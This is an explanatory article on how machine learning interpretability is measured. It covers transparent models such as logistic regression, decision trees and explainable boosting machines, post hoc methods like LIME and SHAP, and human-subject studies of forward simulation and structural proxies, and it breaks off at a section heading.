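# How the interpretability of machine learning models is evaluated, and why transparent classifiers tend to be less accurate than black boxes

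## What is a transparent model, and what would it mean to measure interpretability?

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. The subject comes up most often with classifiers, programs that assign a case to one of several classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or default or repayment for a loan applicant. A learning algorithm builds a classifier from past cases with known outcomes. Some classifiers are short enough to write on an index card, while others contain thousands or billions of numbers. Lundberg and Lee (2017) noted in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that accuracy and interpretability are in tension, because the highest accuracy on large modern datasets often comes from complex models that even experts struggle to interpret.

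Accuracy is easy to measure. Researchers hold back part of the data during training, run the finished classifier on that part, and calculate the share of cases it gets right. But this share can be misleading. If 95 of every 100 applicants repay their loans, a classifier that predicts repayment for everybody is 95% accurate and useless. Many studies therefore report AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures ranking. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1.

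### Models that a person can read

A transparent model is one whose decision rule is fully visible and small or regular enough for a person to follow. Many papers call such models "interpretable" or "glass-box". Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) similarly define them in *Position* as models with explicit decision logic and human-scale complexity.

Logistic regression is among the most widely used. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models this way and gives interpretability as a reason. The method multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products to a constant, and turns the resulting score s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Suppose a lender's model has a constant of −2.0, a weight of 0.9 for each late payment and a weight of −0.02 for each thousand of yearly income. An applicant with three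 late payments and an income of 40 thousand scores

−2.0 + 0.9 × 3 − 0.02 × 40 = −0.1

which is a default probability of about 0.475. Each weight has a plain reading. One more late payment adds 0.9 to the score, and so multiplies the odds of default by about 2.5, whoever the applicant is.

A decision tree classifies the same applicant through a chain of questions. Suppose the first question is whether the applicant has had more than two late payments. They have, so the next question is whether their income is below 50 thousand. It is, and the path ends at a leaf where 60 of 100 past borrowers defaulted, so the estimated probability of default is 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, this tree predicts default, while the logistic regression predicts repayment. Both models can be fully inspected, but inspection alone does not show which is right.

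A rule list is closely related to a decision tree. It is a series of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a case determines the prediction. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, describe a stricter kind, the falling rule list, in which the estimated risk must drop from each rule to the next. The highest-risk cases therefore come first, as in medical triage.

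Logistic regression has an obvious limitation, which is that the fourth late payment counts exactly as much as the first. A generalized additive model (GAM) removes it by replacing each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome (for the loan, the probability of default), β₀ is a constant, and fⱼ is the curve for feature xⱼ. The link function g connects the sum to the outcome. For a classifier it is usually the log odds, so the right-hand side is the same kind of score as the −0.1 above. The curve for late payments might climb steeply up to two and then level off. What a GAM cannot express is that a low income matters more for people who also pay late. A GA2M adds a surface for chosen pairs of features:

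g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σⱼ<ₖ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The condition j < k counts each pair once, and a person can look at each surface as a heat map.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM or GA2M whose curves come from boosting. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released it as open-source software in *InterpretML*. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. For the single-feature curves of an EBM, each tree may use only one feature, and the algorithm works through the features in turn, in very small steps. All the trees on income therefore add up to a single step-shaped curve, as *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) explains. To make a prediction, the software looks up one value per curve or surface and adds the values. The curves also depend on training settings. The package's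 default procedure changed in February 2024, and InterpretML's documentation page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* warns that the new defaults may alter the curves' shape.

Ordinary boosted trees can mix features freely. With 500 trees, each four questions deep, scoring the loan applicant takes 2,000 comparisons and a sum of 500 leaf values, drawn from as many as 8,000. A person could do that arithmetic by hand and still learn very little from it. The effect of a late payment is spread over hundreds of trees, and in each tree it depends on the answers to other questions along the path, so no single curve can show it. An EBM may well contain just as many trees, but it is readable because each tree uses only one feature or one pair of features.

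### Explaining a black box afterwards

A black box is a model whose rule is hidden or too complex to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes these two cases, since a function can be opaque only because it is proprietary. If the lender kept its three numbers secret, the logistic regression above would be a black box to every applicant.

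For complex models, researchers have developed post hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour produced after training. Two of the best known, LIME and SHAP, are feature attribution methods, which score each feature's influence on a single prediction. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a small linear model to the black box's behaviour around one case and presents its weights as the explanation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cautions that this linear model can be very different from the network it approximates. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, divides the credit for one prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Exact Shapley values generally take too much computation, so SHAP relies on approximations, which *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022)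 describes. Some of these assume that the features are independent.

A transparent model serves as its own explanation. Rudin describes a post hoc explanation as a separate model that should replicate "most of the behavior" of the black box, so it can be wrong in any particular case. Lipton notes that explaining a model afterwards does not reduce its predictive performance, but that a developer who tunes explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. For many current systems, a transparent model is not an option. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to build a large language model that is interpretable by design.

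### Three senses of transparency

"Transparent" bundles together claims that Lipton pulled apart.

A model as a whole has simulatability if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The two-question tree easily meets this definition. But a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path through it. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 leaves, and someone could trace any single prediction in ten steps without understanding the whole tree. For this reason, Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or trees are inherently interpretable. A deep tree or a linear model with thousands of features may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

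A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, which rules out models built on anonymous or heavily engineered features. Even a clearly labelled weight can mislead. In Lipton's example, the link between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

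A model can have one of these properties and lack another. An EBM with forty curves is decomposable, yet hardly anyone could hold all forty in mind. Researchers also use the terms differently. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) sort the models in a large benchmark by Lipton's three terms. They put decision trees under simulatability, logistic regression and EBMs under decomposability, and k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a case by the most similar stored cases, under algorithmic transparency. They use that last term to mean that the path from input to output is open, which is not what Lipton meant.

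### Why interpretability cannot be read off like accuracy

Computing accuracy requires a model's predictions and the true outcomes. No dataset records whether a reader understood the model, and the answer would differ from reader to reader. A regulator investigating one refused loan needs something different from an engineer looking for a bug. Interpretability also has no common unit. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical example cases). Billa and colleagues ran more than 14,000 model evaluations but did not try to score interpretability, because no objective metric is generally accepted. They mention an earlier study whose criteria ranked decision trees low for interpretability, a result few people in the field would accept.

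Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that interpretability matters when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, meaning that the objective leaves out something people care about. A lender, for example, may want fair decisions but be unable to write down everything that fairness requires. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, which statisticians can quantify. In their view, a system doesn't need to explain itself if its mistakes matter little or if long use has shown that it works, as with machines that sort mail by postal code.

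Lipton cites a medical case from Caruana and colleagues (2015), in which a model of pneumonia deaths assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the data, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died, so learning the pattern improves accuracy on held-out data. A hospital that used the model for triage would have withheld the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk. Someone who reads the model's asthma term can spot the problem, but measuring accuracy on the same data will not reveal it.

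The argument no longer applies once a concern has a formal definition, as some kinds of fairness and privacy do, because researchers can then test for it directly without having to read the model. Lipton also warns against giving up predictive power just to placate institutions that distrust new methods.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) treat interpretability as a latent property that nobody can set or measure directly. A designer can change the number of features or choose whether to show the model's internals. A researcher can then measure whether people predict the model's outputs, follow its good advice and catch its mistakes, as this team did with apartment prices. On this view, a model's interpretability should be judged by what people do with it rather than by the modeller's intuition. One of these outcomes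 may also improve while another gets worse, and a single interpretability score would hide the difference.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that being able to predict a model's outputs is necessary for interpretability but not sufficient, because a person can get the outputs right without understanding how the model works inside. Tests with people can also cover only a small sample of the possible inputs, since even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2^100 possible versions, roughly 10^30.

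### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do, and most later work uses their scheme.

In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real work with the model's help. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and researchers measure whether they make fewer errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such a study to include a demanding baseline, which is how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task. This level gives the strongest evidence because it tests the system on its actual purpose. But it is slow, expensive and takes up experts' time, and a result about one hospital task may not apply to a bank.

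A human-grounded evaluation keeps the essence of the task but simplifies it so that lay people can do it. Lay people are cheaper to recruit than experts and far more numerous, and the experimenter can isolate one factor, such as time pressure. Marcinkevičs and Vogt cite an experiment with LIME in which online workers with no expertise in the subject used explanations to choose the best of several text classifiers. Such results concern the general quality of an explanation and may not hold for experts under real conditions.

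Doshi-Velez and Kim list three tests that suit it:

- In a binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. This records preference, which may have little to do with understanding.
- In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. For the loan applicant the right answer is 0.475, or "repays" at a cut-off of 0.5, even if the applicant later defaults.
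- In counterfactual simulation, participants also see the output and work out what would have to change to get a different one. To bring the applicant's probability below 0.3, one late payment fewer is enough (it gives 0.27). So is about 37,000 more in income.

A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers instead compute a proxy measure, such as the number of leaves in a tree, or the accuracy a classifier loses when they mask the features that an explanation marks as important. This takes little more than computing time. It also avoids a problem that the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) stresses, which is that people can misjudge an explanation when they go by how plausible it looks. But Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend the approach mainly for proxies and model classes that human experiments have already validated. A tree's smaller size, for example, is evidence that it is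 more interpretable only if someone has shown that people understand smaller trees better.

In practice, most papers evaluate explanations without testing them on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI through a keyword search. Only 253 had terms for human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had actually run tests with people. This figure is best treated as a minimum, because the search misses user studies that the abstract does not mention in the expected words. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer set questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 11% included user studies, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness, meaning how accurately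 an explanation reflects what drives the model. An earlier survey of 300 conference papers, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that one in five involved real users in the evaluation. For the main conferences, the true share is probably closer to between a tenth and a fifth.

The existing human studies vary considerably in quality. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many only asked participants whether an explanation seemed explainable or compared it with an obviously bad alternative. Studies of experts doing real tasks are the rarest, though often the most useful for decisions, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Researchers also seldom use results from one level of evaluation to inform another. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers keep improving computed measures without checking whether a better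 score helps anyone do anything.

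## Can people predict what a transparent model will do?

If a model's whole rule is visible and short, someone who reads it should be able to work out its output. Forward simulation tests this directly, but the result depends heavily on how researchers set up the test.

### How a forward-simulation study works

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a strict version for classifiers with two classes. Each participant goes through four rounds:

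1. They study 16 cases, each with its true label and the model's prediction but no explanation.
2. With those cases out of sight, they predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They return to the original 16 cases, which now come with explanations.
4. They predict the model's output for the cases from round 2 again, still without explanations for those cases.

The score is the share of a person's answers that match the model's outputs. Someone who matches 20 of 32 outputs in round 2 and 24 of 32 in round 4 improves from 62.5% to 75%, and the 12.5-point increase counts as the effect of the explanations.

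Round 2 is needed as a baseline because people learn a good deal from examples alone. Participants averaged about 70% on this test before they had seen any explanations. Without this baseline, researchers would credit the explanations with what participants had learned from the examples.

Some explanations also reveal the answer. LIME's output includes the predicted probability, so anyone who sees it can read off the class. Hase and Bansal therefore explain one set of cases and test people on another. They also require an answer to every question, because if participants could skip questions, a method whose explanations fit only a few cases would look good on the ones people chose to answer.

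The least obvious control is to choose test cases so that the model is right in half of them and wrong in the other half. Suppose a loan classifier is right 90% of the time, and a participant knows a lot about lending but nothing about the classifier. If they predict that the model will give the true answer, and they always know the true answer, they score 90%. On the balanced test they score 50%, the same as guessing. The control also works for participants who know less about lending. Someone who finds the true answer with probability p, whether or not the model does, matches the model with probability p where it is right and 1 − p where it is wrong, which averages to 0.5 for any p.

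Hase and Bansal balanced their cases more finely, with equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, and checked that participants knew this. The test therefore contains far more mistakes than the model makes in normal use, so the score does not estimate how often people would predict the model correctly in practice. Also, no group went through rounds 3 and 4 without explanations, so part of any gain could come from seeing the same 16 cases a second time.

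### Four experiments with apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 3,800 participants in four preregistered experiments (the hypotheses were filed before data collection). The model predicted prices in dollars instead of classes, so the researchers measured how far each participant's guess was from the model's prediction rather than counting matches. The model stayed on screen during the test, unlike the explanations in Hase and Bansal's study.

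The model was a linear regression for apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. In its two-feature version,

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

so an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet comes to $840,000. The eight-feature version kept these three numbers and added weights for bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee and the distances to the subway and to a school. Participants saw one version or the other, with the coefficients either shown or hidden, which makes a 2 × 2 design. The researchers picked apartments for which both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, with one exception among the test cases. Any difference in behaviour should therefore come from the presentation. The "black box" in this study was the same simple formula with its numbers covered up, although participants had no way of knowing that.

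The first experiment had 1,250 online workers, including a fifth group that had no model. After ten practice apartments, each person went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. The averages below are for the ten ordinary apartments in the test. The average selling price was about $1.2 million.

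| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance between own estimate and model's price | Error of own estimate against selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
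| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Showing the coefficients reduced the error in simulating the two-feature model by about 36%. For the eight-feature model, showing them raised the error by about 9%, and the people who saw them were the worst of the four groups at simulation. Even the best group was off by $132,000 on average, although two multiplications and a subtraction would have given the answer. Most people presumably estimated instead of calculating. Lipton defines simulatability by what a person could work through in reasonable time, which is different from what people actually do.

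The team had also expected people to follow the small, visible model more closely than the large, hidden one, but found no significant difference (p = 0.5). Following the model mattered because it was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments, where everyone would have done better by adopting its price. Having a model reduced people's errors by roughly 30%, with little difference between presentations. Participants with the small, visible model said they trusted its predictions slightly more, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not act on that trust, and the difference in stated trust did not reappear in the second experiment.

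The last two apartments tested whether people catch the model's mistakes. The researchers invented one of them, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Because the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, it priced this apartment at about $1.5 million. The four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million, and people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003). The researchers had expected the opposite. The other apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. The groups' estimates differed from the model's price by similar amounts, but the estimates of people who saw the coefficients were still further from the selling price.

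In the second experiment, the team divided all prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. With 750 new participants, the pattern was nearly identical. When the coefficients were visible, the simulation error was $12,000 for the two-feature model and $26,000 for the eight-feature model, compared with $20,000 and $22,000 when they were hidden.

### Why did visible coefficients make mistakes harder to catch?

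The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, measured reliance differently. A person's final estimate can be close to the model's price because they changed their mind or because they already agreed. To separate the two, the researchers calculated the weight of advice:

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the person's estimate before seeing the model's price m, and u₂ is their estimate afterwards. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and moves to $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. Again, the small visible model and the large hidden one did not differ significantly (p = 0.2). Nor did people follow the prediction more closely when the researchers attributed it to a "human expert".

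This time, however, visible coefficients did not make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. This may be because participants now priced all twelve apartments before they saw the model, so they had already looked closely at each one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed that a display full of coefficients causes information overload, which makes people overlook an apartment's odd layout. They suspected that anchoring, the pull of a number already in view, made this worse. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess of the model's price while they made their own estimate. Those with the small visible model guessed its price well, so when the model overpriced an apartment, their guess was far too high. Those with a hidden model wrongly assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so their guesses were lower.

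The fourth experiment tested this account with 800 people, using only the two-feature model. The researchers dropped the guessing step, which removed that anchor. They showed half the participants a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

For the three-bathroom apartment, participants without the warning gave average estimates of $1.43 million with visible coefficients and $1.32 million with hidden ones. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million. The model predicted a price of about $1.1 million for an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Without the warning, average estimates for that apartment were $1.03 million with visible coefficients and $0.92 million with hidden ones. With the warning, they were $0.89 million and $0.84 million, and the difference was not significant.

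Anchoring on one's own guess cannot fully explain the results, because there was a gap even without a warning. But the case for overload is weaker than it looks, because the message told people to take the unusual layout into account, which would help whatever the reason they had missed it. The team did not track where participants looked or ask how they reasoned. The experiment does support a simple remedy. The researchers suggest flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own judgement first, and keeping a model's internals hidden until someone asks for them.

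### Classifiers for text and tables

Hase and Bansal used their four-round test and a counterfactual version of it on two tasks, classifying film reviews as positive or negative and predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the counterfactual test, people saw a case and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited version of the case. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 answers in total.

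Most of the methods explained a neural network post hoc. These included LIME, short rules called anchors, and a path of small edits that changes the prediction. Another method replaced the network's final step with a comparison to stored example cases, or prototypes, and predicted the class of the most similar one. The fifth method combined the other four.

Two of Hase and Bansal's 20 comparisons showed a clear improvement. LIME raised scores on the income data by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20), from a baseline of 70.7%. The prototype model raised scores in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (about 1 to 18), but its estimated effect in forward simulation was slightly negative. No method clearly helped with film reviews, where the changes ranged from −1.9 to +3.8 points. About one of the 20 comparisons would be expected to reach significance by chance, so even the two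 positive results deserve some caution. The intervals are also wide, so the study could have missed useful effects.

In one of their failures, the network rated a review as positive, and the anchor explanation was the single word "bittersweet". When that word was replaced with "teary", the output flipped to negative. The rule only described what happens when "bittersweet" is present, so it didn't help predict this change.

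The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction. The combined explanation was among the highest rated, but it produced no clear improvement in either task. Higher ratings did not predict better answers, so asking people whether they understand a model is a poor substitute for testing their understanding.

Unlike these methods, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) showed people a fully transparent classifier, a logistic regression that gives every word a weight and classifies hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The model is right 87.8% of the time and people about 60%, so participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. During training on 20 reviews, one group saw the words highlighted according to their weights and a control group did not. Both groups were then tested on 10 reviews without highlights.

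Seeing the weights made almost no difference to simulation. Participants matched the model on 54.5% of test reviews, compared with 53.1% in the control group, both barely above guessing. Arora and colleagues also asked participants to edit each review to make the model less confident without changing the review's opinion. While the highlights were visible, participants flipped the model's prediction for 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% in the control group. After the highlights were removed, the two groups flipped about the same share (16% and 15%), but those who had seen the weights still lowered the model's confidence by more (8.9 points compared with 5.9).

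People seem to have learned a few associations between words and classes without being able to add up the weights for a whole review. That is plausible for a model with one weight per vocabulary word, because each weight is easy to read but a review has too many to add in one's head.

### Image classifiers built to be interpretable

A readable list of weights helps little with photographs, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Researchers have instead built networks that explain their decisions using regions of the image. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested three such networks and one post hoc method in 19 studies with 50 online participants each, 950 in all.

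Grad-CAM, the post hoc method, produces a heatmap of the regions that contributed to a prediction. BagNet computes evidence for each class from small patches, adds it up and chooses the class with the highest total. ProtoPNet compares regions of the photo with ten stored image patches per class. ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree. The last two are only partly transparent, because a neural network still calculates how similar two patches are.

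The researchers used photos of 200 bird species and hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four candidate species and picked the true one. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also picked the species they thought the model had chosen, which is a form of forward simulation where people can see the explanation. Random guesses would be correct 50% of the time in the first task and 25% in the others.

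| Share of answers, bird photos | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Accepted a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the true species, model right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the true species, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |
| Picked the model's choice, model right | 69.2% | 50.4% | – | – |
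| Picked the model's choice, model wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | – | – |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. The BagNet results are the most informative about simulation because the model follows a very simple rule, choosing the class with the strongest heatmap. Participants saw all four heatmaps, but they identified the model's choice only half of the time when it was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. Knowing the rule did not help, apparently because the heatmaps for the leading candidates look too much alike for people to tell which is strongest.

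People had trouble with ProtoTree for a different reason. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so the tree format was not what confused them. But their ratings of how similar two image patches were barely correlated with the model's scores (0.06). A person can therefore understand the structure of such a tree without being able to predict which branch the model will take.

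The displays may have lowered some of these scores. The full ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, and pilot participants found it overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues showed only part of the path and asked people to decide the last two steps. They also left out most of ProtoPNet's numbers. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE sorts prototypes by class and hides how strongly each one responds, which misrepresents how these models reach a decision, and that fine-grained ratings of vague concepts are unreliable. The objection has some force for the prototype models but does not apply to the BagNet result, because people saw the heatmaps that decide the outcome. Cost is not a major obstacle to better studies, since one of the Grad-CAM studies cost $70 for 50 participants. This weakens one argument for replacing people with language models.

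Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, adapted the HIVE tasks for a pilot study of a newer classifier, IsoPartFormer. The classifier divides a bird into six parts and processes each separately. Its score for a species is the exact sum of the evidence from the parts and from pairs of parts, and users see each part's contribution as a percentage. Each of the 33 participants worked with IsoPartFormer, Grad-CAM and two other part-based classifiers, ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer. The models were right in about half of the trials.

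When participants chose among four explanations, they picked the model's own prediction in 51 of 99 trials for IsoPartFormer, 46 for ProtoViT, 38 for Grad-CAM and 33 for PDiscoFormer. Tomczyk and colleagues did not report a significance test for this measure, and IsoPartFormer's five-trial lead over ProtoViT could easily be due to chance. They did test how often participants found the true species. The rate was highest for IsoPartFormer, at 43.4%, compared with 40.4% for Grad-CAM and 25.3% for PDiscoFormer. Only the difference between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer was significant (p = 0.02, not corrected for multiple comparisons).

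When participants judged whether a single prediction was correct, the order changed. Their average accuracy, with right and wrong predictions weighted equally, was 64.6% with Grad-CAM and 53.4% with IsoPartFormer. The second figure is hard to distinguish from guessing. The samples are small and the confidence intervals overlap, but as with the apartments, people were not best at catching the mistakes of the model they could best predict.

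### From lay participants to experts

The best-supported benefit of transparency in these studies is that people predict a model's output better when the model is very small and they can see its rule. For classifiers, there is little evidence that explanations still help once they are out of sight. LIME improved people's predictions on one tabular dataset, but the word weights of a transparent text classifier brought no gain. Transparency did not lead people to rely more on a model that outperformed them. It also made them worse at catching the model's mistakes, unless a warning or their own earlier judgement had drawn their attention to the case. The image studies cannot show whether transparency helps, because they compared explanations with one another or with chance and had no group without explanations. None of the studies ran a balanced forward-simulation test on a short decision tree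 or rule list, although these are arguably the easiest classifiers for people to simulate.

Nearly all the participants were online workers or students. Kim and colleagues' participants rated their knowledge of machine learning as between having heard of it and knowing the basics. The researchers say an ideal evaluation would involve domain experts, such as bird specialists. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that data scientists or professionals in other fields might behave differently.

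Some of the findings should carry over to experts better than others. Working out a price from two coefficients is no harder for an estate agent than for anyone else, so the gain in simulation probably holds. The trouble with catching mistakes may not carry over, because an agent would likely notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment without needing a red warning, and would know roughly what it should cost. But expertise could also make simulation harder. Participants with a hidden model assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, as they did, and an expert has many more such assumptions to project onto a model. Experts are also the most likely to answer a forward-simulation test with the truth instead of the model's output, so balanced cases matter even more for them. Only studies of experts at work can show whether transparency improves their decisions.

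## Do size and sparsity measure interpretability?

Testing every candidate model on people would take too long, so most researchers who want an interpretable model build a small one and assume that readers will find it easier. Software can measure smallness in several ways. These structural proxies include:

- the number of leaves, or end points, in a decision tree
- the tree's depth, which is the longest chain of questions from the top to a leaf
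- its expected path length, which is the average number of questions per case (the sum of p × d over all leaves, where p is the share of cases that reach a leaf and d is the number of questions on the way there)
- the length of a rule, counted in conditions
- the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model, which is called sparse if it has few
- the order of interactions, meaning the largest number of features that a single term combines (1 for a GAM, 2 for a GA2M)
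- the number of operations needed to compute one prediction

One benchmark on 216 datasets uses such proxies, but they can rank models differently even when the models are of the same kind. For example, two decision trees can each have eight leaves but different shapes. If the tree is balanced, classifying any case takes three questions. If it is a chain, each question sends half of the remaining cases to a leaf and the rest to the next question. The chain's depth is seven, but the average case takes only about two questions (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/64 ≈ 1.98). The two trees are equally simple by number of leaves, but the balanced one is simpler by depth and the chain is simpler by expected path length.

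### One case or the whole model?

Comparing different kinds of model is harder still. Suppose a lender has to choose between the balanced tree and a logistic regression with ten features.

| | Balanced eight-leaf tree | Ten-feature logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Work for one applicant | 3 comparisons | 10 products, 10 sums and a final comparison |
| Numbers in the whole model | 7 thresholds and 8 leaf probabilities | 10 weights and a constant |
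| Effect of one more late payment | Depends on the applicant's other answers | The same weight for everyone |

A refused applicant who wants to check the decision will find the tree far easier to use. An auditor who has to understand the whole model must read 15 numbers in the tree and 11 in the regression. The gap between the applicant's work and the auditor's grows as the tree gets deeper, because its total size increases much faster than the length of the paths through it.

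Even the comparison of whole models depends on what one counts. By number of questions and weights, a tree with seven questions is smaller than a model with ten weights. But there is no standard way to equate the work of answering a question with the work of applying a weight. Checking whether an income is below 50 thousand takes a moment, while most people need to write down the steps to multiply 37.4 by −0.021. *Human knowledge models* covers only formulas that people can evaluate in their heads in real time. It allows at most four yes-or-no variables and four operators such as AND and OR, and it excludes linear regression because it requires multiplying decimals.

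A path through a tree can also be longer than the reason for the decision. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has more than two late payments or an income below 20 thousand, and the tree checks late payments first. An applicant with one late payment and an income of 15 thousand goes through both checks, but the income alone is enough for a refusal. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations read off interpretable models by hand can contain arbitrarily many redundant features. For trees and rule lists, software can remove the redundancy efficiently.

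### Longer rules, new concepts and repeated terms

Experiments can test whether any of these counts matters to readers. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied decision sets, collections of if-then rules without a fixed order. They wrote the rules by hand and made them about aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In half of the experiments the rules described which foods an alien likes, and in the other half which drugs treat its symptoms. The longer report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), includes the rule that an alien gets spices, or vegetables with grains, if it is calm, or if it is nodding on a sunny day.

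The team varied three things:

- Size: a decision set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each rule's output had 2 or 5 terms.
- New concepts: the rules relied on 1, 3 or 5 intermediate concepts, each a combination of inputs. The researchers either gave the concept a name and defined it on a separate line, or spelled it out inside the rules.
- Repetition: the inputs that described the alien appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the rules.

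Participants could see the rules while they worked out a recommendation, checked a suggested one, or judged whether changing one input would make a suggestion right or wrong. The researchers recruited 900 online workers, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed the 367 who passed a practice test and took no more than five minutes on any question. The table shows the estimated change in response time for correct answers only.

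| Change to the rules | Prescriptions | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the inputs | +1.9 | +0.9 |

Going from two lines to ten therefore adds about 8 to 9 seconds, and going from one new concept to five adds about 24 seconds. The effect of concepts was significant in both settings after correction for multiple tests, while repetition had no significant effect in either. For size, the paper's text reports a significant effect only for recipes, but its table of coefficients shows one only for prescriptions.

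None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this is why the effects appeared in response time instead. Difficulty ratings mostly followed the same pattern as response time. The order of the three factors was also the same across tasks, although participants were slower and made more errors on questions about a changed input than on plain simulation.

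These results partly support length as a proxy for interpretability, but they suggest that designers have put effort into the wrong thing. Some learning algorithms for decision sets penalise overlap between rules, which is close to the repetition that hardly mattered here. Naming a recurring combination of conditions makes rules shorter, and the researchers expected this to help, but it made people slower. Participants did better with a few long lines than with more short ones. The names were new to them, though, and a doctor who reads "sepsis" in a rule would probably not need to look up the definition. The sample also limits the findings, because more than half of the recruits were left out of the analysis and the rest were already good at following logical rules.

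### Counting operations across model types

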